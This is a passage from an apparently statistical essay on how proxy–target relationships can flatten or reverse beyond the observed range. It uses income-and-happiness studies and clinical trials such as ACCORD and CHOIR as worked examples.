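Basketball has too few highly talented teams to tell the two apart. In the ten seasons of data, talent and winning had a correlation of 0.35, and only about 27 teams, or 2.7 a season, were beyond the supposed peak. With that few teams, the standard error of the slope is roughly 0.5, which is larger than the slope itself. It would take about 1,600 such teams, or 600 seasons, to detect a halved slope, and about 100 teams, or nearly 40 seasons, to detect a complete reversal from 0.35 to −0.35.

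### Beyond the observed range

Predictions become less certain further from the mean. For a straight line fitted to n cases in standardised units, the standard error of the predicted average at proxy value u is about

√(1 − r²)·√((1 + u²)/n).

More flexible curves have larger errors at a distance. The table compares them for 1,000 cases with a correlation of 0.8.

| Proxy value | Expected cases above it | Error of straight line | Error of quadratic | Error of cubic |
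|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 12 | practically none | 0.23 | 1.9 | 13 |

The last row is roughly Robert Wadlow's height. If height and skill had a correlation of 0.8, the straight line would give him an expected skill of 9.6, with a standard error of only 0.23. The error is this small because the calculation assumes that the line stays straight all the way to 12. The cubic's error of 13 better reflects how little we can learn from the data, but it still assumes that a single cubic formula holds throughout, and no formula for ordinary growth accounts for a pituitary disorder.

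More data from the same range would reduce these errors but would not show whether the relationship changes beyond that range. Two curves that match up to the highest observed proxy value and differ above it fit the data equally well, so no test on those data can distinguish them.

Even a second mechanism that operates within the observed range can be too rare to notice. If the scout checks 1,000 randomly chosen ratings and finds that the clerk garbled none of them, he can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only error rates above about 0.3 percent. At a rate of 0.3 percent, garbled ratings would still make up about 74 percent of all ratings of 6. To learn what happens at 6, he would have to check those ratings directly or find out how the clerk works.

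## Income and wellbeing as a test case

Research on income and happiness uses much larger samples than research on basketball teams. Income is the proxy, and the target is emotional wellbeing, or how good or bad people feel from day to day. Many people believe that money makes people happier up to some comfortable level and then stops mattering. Since 2010, researchers have reported a plateau at about $75,000 a year, no plateau, a plateau only among unhappy people, and a plateau at about $200,000. The last three findings come from the same data.

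### A plateau near $75,000

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton started the dispute with their 2010 paper, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup telephone survey of Americans. Respondents answered yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether they had felt enjoyment, worry or sadness for much of it, and rated their lives as a whole on a ladder from 0 to 10.

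The survey recorded income in bands, so the evidence for a plateau comes from comparing the top three bands.

| Comparison | Reports of happiness, enjoyment and smiling | Reports of worry and sadness | Rating of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000–120,000 against $60,000–90,000 | 0.8 percentage points higher | 1.3 percentage points lower | 0.23 higher |
| Over $120,000 against $90,000–120,000 | 0.35 points higher (not significant) | 0.13 points higher (not significant) | 0.23 higher |

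Ratings of life kept rising with income, but people in the top two bands reported about the same feelings. If feelings in those two bands are equal, the plateau must begin between $60,000 and $90,000. The famous figure of $75,000 is just the midpoint of that band.

Kahneman and Deaton concluded that higher incomes bring "no improvement whatever" in feelings beyond that point. Their data support this more strongly for worry and sadness than for positive feelings. The last difference in positive feelings was 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance, so the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 0.7 points. They also warned that they had compared people with different incomes and had not tracked the same people as their incomes changed.

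### A straight line in log income

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) measured feelings as they happened. An app prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments, typically three times a day, to answer "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected about 1.7 million reports and averaged them for each person.

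Average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income. The slope was 0.109 standard deviations of happiness per unit of log income up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it. At that slope, doubling income goes with about 0.08 standard deviations more happiness, whatever the starting income.

The slope varied with how important people said money was to them. It was more than four times as steep for those one standard deviation above average on that question as for those one standard deviation below.

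The participants chose to use the app, so they were not a representative sample, although their incomes closely matched census figures. Killingsworth argues that a biased sample would be unlikely to produce such a straight line. This is a reasonable argument about the line's shape, but a bias that rose or fell steadily with income could still change its slope.

### What a correlation of 0.09 predicts

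The correlation between log income and happiness in these data is only 0.09. If the relationship is linear and constant, someone three standard deviations above average in log income is expected to be 0.27 standard deviations (3 × 0.09) happier than average. If log incomes follow a bell curve, that person's household earns roughly a million dollars a year. About 39 percent of people at that income would still be less happy than the average person.

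The richest of 33,391 people would be about 4.1 standard deviations above average in log income, so we would expect their happiness to be at about the 64th percentile. Similarly, we would expect the happiest person to have an income of about $115,000. A straight-line relationship between log income and happiness, with no plateau, therefore predicts that many millionaires will be unhappy and that the richest people will not be the happiest.

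If happiness stopped rising at $100,000, people earning a million dollars would be only about 0.02 standard deviations happier than average, instead of 0.27 if it kept rising. In either case, a single person with that income could easily be miserable. Reliably telling a plateau from a continued rise would take about 125 people earning a million dollars who were otherwise comparable with everyone else.

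Effects this small can still matter compared with other influences on mood. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income had about as much effect as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

### The joint reanalysis

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to explain why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three looked for the plateau in the smartphone data, suspecting that it existed only among an unhappy minority.

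They used *quantile regression*, which follows a given position in the distribution instead of the average. In effect, it ranks the people at each income from least to most happy and compares people at the same percentile, such as the 15th, across incomes. They divided incomes at $100,000 to match the 2010 plateau after inflation. The table gives their slopes for the less happy part of the distribution, in points on a 100-point scale per unit of log income.

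| Percentile of happiness | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 10th | 1.75 | 0.52 |
| 15th | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 20th | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| 25th | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 30th | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 35th | 1.26 | 1.21 |

At the 15th percentile of wellbeing, doubling income is associated with a rise of about 1.3 points when income is below $100,000, but only 0.2 points when it is above. The slopes above $100,000 are not significantly different from zero at the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles, and the 20th is borderline. At the median, the slope doesn't change significantly at $100,000. At the 85th percentile, it becomes steeper above $100,000 (p = 0.023).

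If these slopes are right, average wellbeing rises steadily with income while the spread changes. As income rises, the unhappiest people catch up a little below $100,000, and the happiest pull away above it. The two changes roughly cancel out in the average, so it follows a straight line. The average-target curve is then the same at all incomes, but the relationship is not fully constant, because the scatter around the curve depends on income.

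### How yes-or-no questions can produce a plateau

Killingsworth and colleagues attribute the 2010 plateau to a ceiling effect. At high incomes, people's answers averaged 89 percent of the best possible score for positive feelings and 81 percent for worry and sadness. Such questions can identify unhappy people but can't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the questions to a dementia test that most healthy people pass easily, which can measure how severe someone's dementia is but reveals little about differences in normal intelligence.

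A yes-or-no question about happiness shows a plateau whenever the share of people above its threshold stays the same, however the rest of the distribution changes. Suppose happiness among people earning $100,000 follows a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 15, and people answer "yes" if their happiness is above 49.5. About 85 percent will say yes. If the average among people earning $200,000 is 66 and the standard deviation is 16, the 15th percentile is still about 49.5, so about 85 percent still say yes despite the higher average.

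This example depends on the change in spread. If the standard deviation had stayed at 15, the share saying yes would have risen to about 86.5 percent, a difference Kahneman and Deaton could easily have detected with the more than 110,000 people in their top two bands. Killingsworth suggested in 2021 that a lack of room at the top of the scale could explain the plateau. In this model, the lack of room hides most of the improvement among happy people, but any improvement among people near the threshold still raises the share saying yes. The joint explanation therefore also depends on the unhappiest people no longer getting happier as income rises, and critics have questioned the evidence for that.

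### Does the unhappy minority reach a plateau?

Arslan (2024), *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint paper took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the smartphone data. The joint paper also fitted separate lines below and above the threshold, without requiring them to meet. At the 15th percentile, fitted happiness jumps at $100,000 and is then nearly flat. The joint paper does not explain why unhappy people should suddenly become happier at that income.

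The two-lines test has a similar gap between its lines by design. This matters for a claim about a plateau because some of the gain that a continuous line would spread over higher incomes can end up in the gap instead.

Arslan reanalysed the data without assuming a threshold. For the 15th percentile, a straight line fitted well up to $200,000, and a flexible curve kept rising past $100,000. Too few people earned more than $200,000 to be sure of the curve's shape beyond that point. When he tested the models on data left out of the fit, the curved models predicted slightly better at the lower percentiles, but all the differences were within two standard errors. When he fitted two lines that had to meet at the threshold, their slopes didn't differ significantly at any percentile he examined.

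This seriously weakens the case for a plateau among the unhappy, but it doesn't rule one out. The joint paper's slope of 0.34 at the 15th percentile has a standard error of about 0.34, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a slope of 1.0, which is not far below the slopes for happier people. Arslan used one average per person because the individual reports were not public. He suggests that modeling those reports could give a clearer answer.

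Even if the flattening is real, it may not mean that money stops helping unhappy people. Arslan suggests that the effect of extra income may instead become less predictable, with most people using it well and a few making themselves miserable. Arslan also suggests that people may benefit only from the money they can spend. The study measured only gross income, and taxes, debts and living costs can weaken the link between the two.

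### A plateau at $200,000

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the two separate lines but used the data to determine where to divide them. The best-fitting break was between $175,000 and $250,000. Happiness rose with log income below the break, and average happiness was flat above it. With the break set at $200,000, happiness was also flat above it at all five percentiles he examined, including the 85th, where the joint paper had found steeper gains.

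This break could be spurious, like any break chosen because it fits the data well, and there is little data above it. Just over 9 percent of the sample, or about 3,000 people, earned more than $200,000. Their incomes are recorded as only three values ($250,000, $400,000 and $625,000), with $625,000 used for everyone above $500,000. Fitting a line to that group therefore means estimating a slope and an intercept from only three average levels of happiness.

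With about 3,000 people and such a narrow range of log incomes, we estimate that the upper slope has a standard error of about 0.055, half the slope of 0.11 that Killingsworth found. A study this size could easily find a slope close to zero when happiness in fact kept rising at the usual rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 0.11 to zero, a study would need about 6,000 people with incomes above $200,000, even if we knew in advance at what income the slope changed.

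Bennedsen is similarly cautious, noting that his model assumes straight lines with a single break, that grouping incomes into bands may bias the results, and that the analysis leaves out other influences on happiness. His paper is useful mainly as a warning about the earlier ones, because the same data provide evidence of steeper gains among the happiest people when the break is set at $100,000 and of no gains for anyone when it is set at $200,000.

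### Do other surveys find the same link?

The dispute about the shape of the curve can obscure a more basic disagreement about whether income is substantially linked to how happy people feel. Kudrna and Kushlev (2022), in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, studied time-use diaries from 33,976 Americans, who rated how happy they had felt during three activities the previous day. Before adjusting for other differences between people, the link between happiness and log income implied a correlation of less than 0.01. A correlation of 0.09 would have been unmistakable in a sample that large. German diaries also showed no substantial link.

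The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. The diaries asked people how happy they were during particular activities, while Killingsworth's main question covered good and bad feelings on a single scale. In his data, happiness and sadness were not simply opposites, and below $80,000, higher income was linked more strongly to fewer negative feelings than to more positive ones. But he also found more positive feelings at higher incomes, so the questions can't fully explain the difference.

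When Kudrna and Kushlev divided the American incomes into 16 bands, a test of all the bands together found only weak evidence, before adjustments, that happiness differed between them. People on $35,000 to $40,000 seemed happier than those on $150,000 or more, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 6. This could suggest a reversal, but it was one of 120 possible pairwise comparisons. The German bands differed more clearly, but with no regular pattern.

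Life satisfaction, the target in many other studies, has a stronger link with income. Killingsworth found a correlation of 0.17, and Kahneman and Deaton found no plateau in people's ratings of their lives. However, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, report a plateau in two countries. They analysed surveys of more than a million people with algorithms that don't assume a particular shape for the curve. After they controlled for other differences between people, life satisfaction stopped rising once household income, adjusted for household size, reached about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany.

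The United States data showed no plateau, but the top income band began at $100,000, so a plateau above that would have been invisible. The European results also need some caution. The algorithms combine many decision trees, and each tree predicts the same satisfaction for everyone in a group. If there are too few high earners to divide into smaller groups, the curve will be flat at the top whether or not satisfaction is still rising. The analysis also adjusted for health and home ownership. If money improves either of those, the adjustment removes part of the benefit of income from the estimate.

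Wellbeing may instead depend on a person's income rank. Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026), in *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, used data on more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. When their model included both income and income rank within the country, only rank predicted life ratings. Moving from the lowest rank to the highest was associated with an increase of 0.97 points on a ten-point ladder.

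Wellbeing can rise in a straight line with income rank and still appear to plateau when plotted against dollars. In Killingsworth's sample, going from $45,000 to $85,000 moves someone from the 25th percentile to the 50th, which would add about 0.24 points. Someone on $200,000 is already at about the 91st percentile, so no increase could add more than 0.09 points. This calculation extends Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues' line beyond their data, because they excluded the top and bottom 5 percent of incomes. Rank also stopped predicting wellbeing when they based rank on income adjusted for household size.

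### What if the steps on the answer scale are unequal?

All these slopes depend on treating equal steps on the answer scale as equal amounts of wellbeing. Suppose typical satisfaction is 6 out of 10 at an income of $50,000, 7 at $100,000 and 8 at $200,000. Plotted against log income, these points form a straight line. But if the step from 7 to 8 represents only half as much wellbeing as the step from 6 to 7, the second doubling of income brings half as much benefit as the first.

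Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tested how people use these scales. They asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to move sliders to show how far apart they considered the answers from 0 to 10 to be. The average was about 0.17 on a measure where 0 means equal spacing and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale, so people usually depart only a little from equal spacing.

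They then examined how such departures would affect published research on wellbeing. The direction of the link with income was fairly robust, but its size relative to other effects, such as that of unemployment, could change substantially. The curvature of the income line is also vulnerable, because it depends on comparing the sizes of gains at different points on the scale.

If the 15th-percentile answer is the same at $100,000 and $300,000, stretching or squeezing the happiness scale can't create a difference. The same is true of Bennedsen's finding that all the percentiles are flat above $200,000. Both results still assume that rich and poor people use the scale in the same way. But the steeper gains among the happiest people could be partly an effect of the scale, if a point near the top represents a smaller change in happiness than a point in the middle.

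### Millionaires and the very rich

Few surveys include enough rich people to extend the curve much beyond $500,000 a year. In *Money and Happiness*, Killingsworth (2024) therefore compared 33,269 Americans with two other samples, one of 2,129 millionaires and one of 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. He found the wealthy groups were significantly happier than people earning over $500,000. The gap in happiness between wealthy and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle- and low-income people.

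On a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, the low-income group averaged just above 4 and the wealthy groups close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. The difference is large, but the wealthy samples included no measurements of momentary feelings, so they can't directly settle the original dispute.

The samples also differ in much more than money. The millionaires came from *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018). Only 24 percent of them lived in the United States, 70 percent were men, and their median age was between 45 and 54. The participants in Killingsworth's smartphone study were all American and employed, 36 percent were men, and their median age was 33. The Forbes group came from a list published in 1983, decades before the smartphone study. Any of these differences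 could affect satisfaction, as could differences in who agrees to take part.

Comparisons within the millionaire sample avoid some of these problems and show much smaller differences. Average satisfaction ranged only from 5.79 to 5.97 across four bands of wealth, the lowest starting at $1.5 million and the highest at $15 million. People with $3 million to $7.9 million were no more satisfied than people with less. Those with $8 million to $14.9 million were slightly more satisfied, but the difference for those above $15 million was not quite significant. In a second sample of 2,026 millionaires, only those with more than $10 million were happier than the least wealthy, and again only modestly.

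If money explained most of the large gap between the samples, satisfaction would probably rise more clearly among the millionaires, whose wealth varied at least fivefold. Either satisfaction levels off among them or something other than money accounts for much of the gap. Millionaires with incomes above $1 million were less satisfied than those with incomes under $50,000, which hints at a reversal, but the difference was small and only about 70 people had incomes that high.

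### Having money and receiving money

None of these curves shows what would happen to a particular person who became richer. Happier people may earn more, and good health may raise both income and happiness. Killingsworth found that most of the link remained after he adjusted for age, sex, marriage and education, but he could not adjust for every factor that might explain it.

The percentile slopes are even harder to interpret as effects. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that reading them as effects on unhappy people requires assuming *rank invariance* or something close to it. Under rank invariance, people would keep the same place in the happiness ranking if their incomes changed.

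Suppose a large raise changes three people's happiness scores from 40, 60 and 80 to 60, 40 and 90. The lowest score is still 40, so the bottom of the distribution looks unchanged, even though the raise made the unhappiest person much happier and the second person less happy. The joint paper says it uses "increase" and "gain" only to describe associations, but its statement that the unhappy group's suffering diminishes very little beyond $100,000 sounds like a claim about an effect.

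Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides which players win. Donnelly and colleagues describe two lottery studies. In 1978, Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners, whose prizes averaged about $480,000, with non-winners from the same areas. The winners were no happier and took less pleasure in ordinary activities. In 2007, Gardner and Oswald studied 137 winners, whose prizes averaged about $200,000. These winners had more mental stress in the year they won, but their psychological wellbeing had improved slightly after two years.

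The famous 1978 study included only 22 lottery winners, far too few to test the effect in question. Under Killingsworth's slope, a prize that doubled someone's income for life would raise their wellbeing by about 0.08 standard deviations. The average of 22 people has a standard error of about 0.21 standard deviations, before allowing for chance variation in the comparison group. Detecting such a small gain reliably would take about 2,600 winners and as many non-winners. The study can rule out an enormous lasting gain, but not the modest one that the income surveys predict.

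A large prize also differs from a salary because it arrives all at once and without extra work, while a better-paid job may bring longer hours, more status or more control. In Killingsworth's data, people's sense of control over their lives statistically accounted for 74 percent of the link between income and happiness. If that control comes more from the job than from the money, winning a lottery could have little effect on happiness even though high earners are happier because of their work.

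### Averages, unhappy people and the very rich

The evidence is against a plateau in average happiness at $75,000 or $100,000 in the United States. Killingsworth used a continuous scale that left room to record improvement, and the slope was as steep above $80,000 as below it. Bennedsen's analysis does not rule out a plateau starting at about $200,000. But the time-use diaries showed almost no link between income and happiness at any income level, so the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

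The claim that unhappy people stop benefiting above $100,000 is plausible but weakly supported. It fits the 2010 answers well, but it depends on a threshold that the smartphone data don't clearly support. It also doesn't establish whether a raise would help an unhappy person, because none of the people compared received a raise.

Very rich people report higher life satisfaction than people on ordinary incomes, but we don't know how much of the difference comes from their money. The small differences among millionaires could reflect either a slow rise in satisfaction with wealth or a levelling off, and there is no good evidence of a reversal. To find out which pattern holds for day-to-day feelings, researchers would need to survey several thousand people with high incomes, using the same questions and recruitment methods as for everyone else.

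## Dose and response as a test case

The income surveys compared people who already had different incomes. Medical researchers can often get stronger evidence by randomly assigning patients to treatments that move a proxy to an unusual level. But if patients then do badly, it may still be unclear whether the unusual proxy value harmed them or the treatment harmed them in some other way.

A *dose–response curve* shows the average response at each dose of a substance. If the dose is the proxy and health is the target, the curve is an average-target curve.

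### Why a dose can reverse its effect

The body builds selenium, a trace element in food, into enzymes that protect cells from damage. People who get far too little can develop heart muscle disease, and people who get far too much can lose their hair and nails. American guidelines recommend 55 micrograms a day for adults and set an upper limit of 400.

In a simple model, a nutrient's benefit at dose d is d/(d + 1), which levels off because the body can use only so much. Its harm is d/25, because each unit does the same small amount of damage.

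| Dose | Benefit | Harm | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 1.60 | −0.62 |

The net effect peaks at a dose of 4, and a dose of 24 is no better than none. The processes behind the benefit and the harm don't change at high doses, but the benefit levels off while the harm keeps growing, so the harm eventually overtakes it. Someone who had seen only doses up to 2 and expected more to be better would be making the mistake that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency.

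*Hormesis* means that a substance has opposite effects at low and high doses, usually stimulation at low doses and inhibition at high ones. *Stress responses, vitagenes and hormesis as critical determinants in aging and longevity* traces the idea to Hugo Schulz, who reported in 1888 that disinfectants had this effect on yeast. Southam and Ehrlich introduced the word in 1943, after finding that small amounts of red cedar extract made fungi grow faster.

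Most research on hormesis concerns substances that organisms don't need. One proposed explanation is that an organism responds to slight damage by repairing more than it lost. According to *Hormesis*, a 2026 review, the stimulation usually peaks at only 30 to 60 percent above the level in untreated controls. An effect of that size is easy to measure in dishes of yeast but much harder to detect in people, because people with different exposures also differ in many other ways. Stimulation is also not always beneficial, since a person would not want every kind of cell to grow faster.

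### A reversed link or a harmful treatment

Doctors often judge a treatment by a measurement such as blood pressure, because the health outcomes they care about take years to appear. Suppose that each unit of improvement in the measurement always adds one unit of health. A drug at dose a improves the measurement by √a, but its side effects cost a/4 units of health. The patient's overall gain is

√a − a/4.

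At a dose of 4, the measurement improves by 2 and health by 1. At a dose of 16, the measurement improves by 4 and health doesn't improve at all. If we write u for the improvement in the measurement, the gain in health is u − u²/4. A plot of health against the measurement looks exactly like a reversal, even though a better measurement never harms anyone.

If the drug itself is doing the harm, a gentler way of reaching the same measurement would be better. This is a form of causal Goodhart, like platform shoes that injure the player's feet. But if the link between the measurement and health has reversed, every way of reaching that value is bad.

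### ACCORD and blood sugar

Doctors monitor diabetes with *A1C*, the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) with sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point of A1C goes with a 15 to 20 percent higher risk of cardiovascular disease (Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues, 2010, *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*).

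The ACCORD trial tested whether bringing A1C close to normal would prevent heart attacks and strokes. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or were at high risk of it. Their average age was 62, and their median A1C was 8.1 percent. The table combines figures from *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, by Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008), and *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, by Hoogwerf (2008), one of the trial's investigators.

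| | Intensive treatment | Standard treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,128 | 5,123 |
| Target A1C | Below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% |
| Median A1C after one year | 6.4% | 7.5% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 352 | 371 |
| Non-fatal heart attacks | 186 | 235 |
| Deaths from any cause | 257 | 203 |

The investigators stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more patients had died on it, about one extra death for every 95 patients. The *hazard ratio* for death, which compares the death rates in the two groups over time, was 1.22 (95 percent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46).

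The groups' A1C differed by 1.1 points, so the observational pattern predicts 14 to 18 percent fewer cardiovascular events with intensive treatment. The trial found 10 percent fewer, with a confidence interval from 22 percent fewer to 4 percent more, which is compatible with the prediction. Non-fatal heart attacks fell by about a quarter. The deaths were the surprising result, so whether the proxy failed depends on which outcome it is meant to predict.

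Riddle and colleagues examined whether low A1C itself was dangerous. Within the intensive group, the risk of death increased steadily with average A1C from 6 to 9 percent. The intensive group seemed to have a higher risk than the standard group only among patients whose average A1C stayed above 7 percent. The researchers concluded that low A1C was unlikely to be the main cause of the extra deaths.

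This is weaker evidence than it looks, because patients who respond to treatment differ from those who don't. Suppose intensive treatment raises everyone's death rate by 22 percent, and 40 percent of patients are hard to treat and have twice the death rate of the others. If easily treated patients on standard treatment have a death rate of 1, the average rate on standard treatment is 1.4, and nearly everyone on it stays above 7 percent. On intensive treatment, the easily treated patients get below 7 percent and have a rate of 1.22, while the rest stay above it and have a rate of 2.44. Intensive treatment would seem safe below 7 percent and dangerous above it, even though it raised everyone's death rate by the same proportion.

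Riddle and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but only for those the trial had recorded, and they urged caution. In the standard group, risk was lowest at an A1C between 7 and 8 percent, not at the bottom of the range. So the same low A1C went with low risk in one group but not in the other, which suggests that how a patient reaches that level matters. Illness, for example, can lower blood sugar without treatment. *All-Cause Mortality in Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*, a 2014 cohort study, found higher mortality at both low and high A1C, but its design can't separate the effect of a low level from the effect of whatever caused it.

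### What killed the extra patients?

*Hypoglycaemia*, or dangerously low blood sugar, was the obvious possible cause of the extra deaths. At least one severe episode requiring help occurred in 16 percent of patients in the intensive group, compared with 5 percent in the standard group. *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes* (Bonds, Miller and colleagues, 2010) found that patients with severe episodes were more likely to die in both groups. But intensive treatment was associated with a 25 percent higher death rate among patients who had never needed medical help for an episode, and a lower death rate among those who had. Reviewers judged that hypoglycaemia had definitely played a part in only one of 451 deaths.

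This makes hypoglycaemia an unlikely explanation for most of the extra deaths, but doesn't rule it out, because an unwitnessed episode at night might leave no record. The 2026 review *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* still describes the harm as related to hypoglycaemia.

High insulin doses were another suspected cause of cardiovascular deaths. In *Insulin Dose and Cardiovascular Mortality in the ACCORD Trial*, Siraj, Rubin and colleagues (2015) found that each additional unit per kilogram of body weight per day was associated with an 83 percent higher risk of cardiovascular death. But sicker patients had needed more insulin, and after the researchers adjusted for patients' health at the start, the increase fell to 21 percent and was no longer statistically significant. With all their adjustments, the association disappeared.

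Hoogwerf reports that the drug rosiglitazone didn't explain the deaths either. But 91 percent of the intensive group had taken it, compared with 58 percent of the standard group, so the drug's effect is hard to separate from that of the whole strategy.

One reanalysis of the trial reached the opposite conclusion. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues, 2023) estimated that intensive treatment reduced the death rate by 36 percent. Its method allowed for patients switching treatments, but it defined intensive treatment as taking two or more glucose-lowering drugs. By that definition, 82 percent of the standard group departed from their assigned treatment at least once, even though a patient could take two drugs to reach an A1C of 7.5 percent and still be following the trial's rules. The estimate therefore measures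 the effect of taking more drugs rather than the effect of aiming for a lower A1C.

Hoogwerf describes the ADVANCE trial, which compared A1C levels of 6.5 and 7.3 percent in 11,140 patients. The hazard ratio for death was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.06. ADVANCE reached nearly the same A1C as ACCORD without the extra deaths. We calculate that the two hazard ratios are 2.4 standard errors apart, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Their average, weighted toward the more precise one, is about 1.01.

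Hoogwerf also describes an older British trial in which 13.5 per 1,000 obese patients on metformin died each year, compared with 18.9 per 1,000 on insulin or a sulfonylurea (another type of diabetes drug). He takes this as a hint that the method of lowering blood sugar may matter as much as the level. The evidence is mixed, though, because in a smaller part of the same trial, adding metformin to a sulfonylurea was associated with more deaths.

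Results for a newer drug also count against the idea that a lower A1C is deadly however patients reach it. The American College of Cardiology's *SURPASS-CVOT* (2026) describes a trial that assigned about 13,200 people with diabetes and cardiovascular disease to tirzepatide or dulaglutide. Tirzepatide lowered A1C more, and its manufacturer reported 16 percent fewer deaths with it, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Tirzepatide demonstrates cardiovascular protection in head-to-head trial with dulaglutide*. Tirzepatide also reduced weight more, so the trial doesn't establish that lower blood sugar prevented any deaths.

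ACCORD is therefore good evidence that one way of lowering A1C did harm. There is only weak evidence that the link between blood sugar and health had reversed, but nobody has identified which part of the treatment caused the harm.

### CHOIR and haemoglobin

Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so people with kidney disease often have low haemoglobin. Doctors can treat this with epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone. In observational studies, patients with haemoglobin above 12 grams per decilitre had fewer complications and deaths from cardiovascular disease.

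*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, which was designed to detect a 25 percent reduction in bad outcomes from a higher hemoglobin target. The trial assigned 715 patients to a target of 13.5 g/dL and 717 to a target of 11.3 g/dL. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or were hospitalized with heart failure, compared with 97 in the low-target group. The hazard ratio was 1.34 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life improved by similar amounts in both groups.

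The trial had weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, and 38 percent of patients left early without having one of these events. More patients in the high-target group had a history of high blood pressure or heart bypass surgery. *Time-updated patterns of hemoglobin and hematocrit and the risk of CKD progression* (2025) notes that some researchers doubted the conclusion because of such differences, including more severe heart failure in the high-target group at the start.

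But in a companion trial, CREATE, cardiovascular events were also more common among high-target patients. According to NEJM Clinician, 19.3 percent of them had one, compared with 15.6 percent of the others. That difference was not significant, but the high-target patients were also more likely to start dialysis. The higher target may have done less harm than CHOIR's estimate suggests, but there is little sign that it brought the expected benefit.

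As in ACCORD, the high-target group mostly missed its target, with haemoglobin averaging only 12.6. Its patients also received more epoetin, about 11,200 units a week compared with 6,300 in the low-target group. The harm could have come from the extra red blood cells or from other effects of the drug, and Singh and colleagues said their trial didn't show why it occurred.

*Effects of the dose of erythropoiesis stimulating agents on cardiovascular events* (Strippoli, 2010) argued that the dose might be responsible and noted that no trial had tested this. It described a trial that would assign patients to high or low fixed doses. This would prevent doctors from giving more of the drug to patients who respond poorly, but patients on the higher dose would still tend to have higher haemoglobin. A cleaner test would bring patients to the same haemoglobin by different means.

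British guidelines already treat the method of raising haemoglobin as important. The *Renal association clinical practice guideline on Anaemia of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2017) suggests applying its haemoglobin targets only to patients on drugs of this type, not to those who take iron alone. There would be no reason for that exception if the haemoglobin level itself were the danger.

### Very high HDL cholesterol

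HDL particles carry cholesterol in the blood, including back to the liver for disposal. People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have less heart disease, which is why many people call it "good" cholesterol. In several large studies, however, death rates rise again at very high HDL levels.

*High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* (Rodriguez, 2021) describes this pattern in Danish and Canadian data. *HDL Is Not Dead Yet* covers 631,000 Canadians and six community cohorts, and *Extremely high HDL cholesterol paradoxically increases the risk of all-cause mortality* (2025) covers a Korean cohort. The HDL levels below are in milligrams per decilitre, and ordinary values are roughly 40 to 60.

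| Study | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen studies | More deaths above 97 | More deaths at 135 and above |
| Canadian cohort | More deaths above 70 | More deaths above 90 |
| Korean cohort | More deaths above 80, in men without diabetes | No significant increase above 75 |
| Six community cohorts | No further fall in heart disease above 90 | No further fall in heart disease above 75 |

The six community cohorts suggest saturation and the others suggest a reversal, though they measured different outcomes. The turning point also ranges from 70 to 97 in men. Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers adjusted for other risks. *Is a High HDL-Cholesterol Level Always Beneficial?* (2021) reports that men in the six cohorts with very high HDL died more often, but that this excess shrank after adjustment. *Association between extremely high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and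 adverse cardiovascular outcomes* (2023) reports that the excess in the Canadian data remained after adjustment for drinking, which is an important alternative explanation because alcohol raises HDL.

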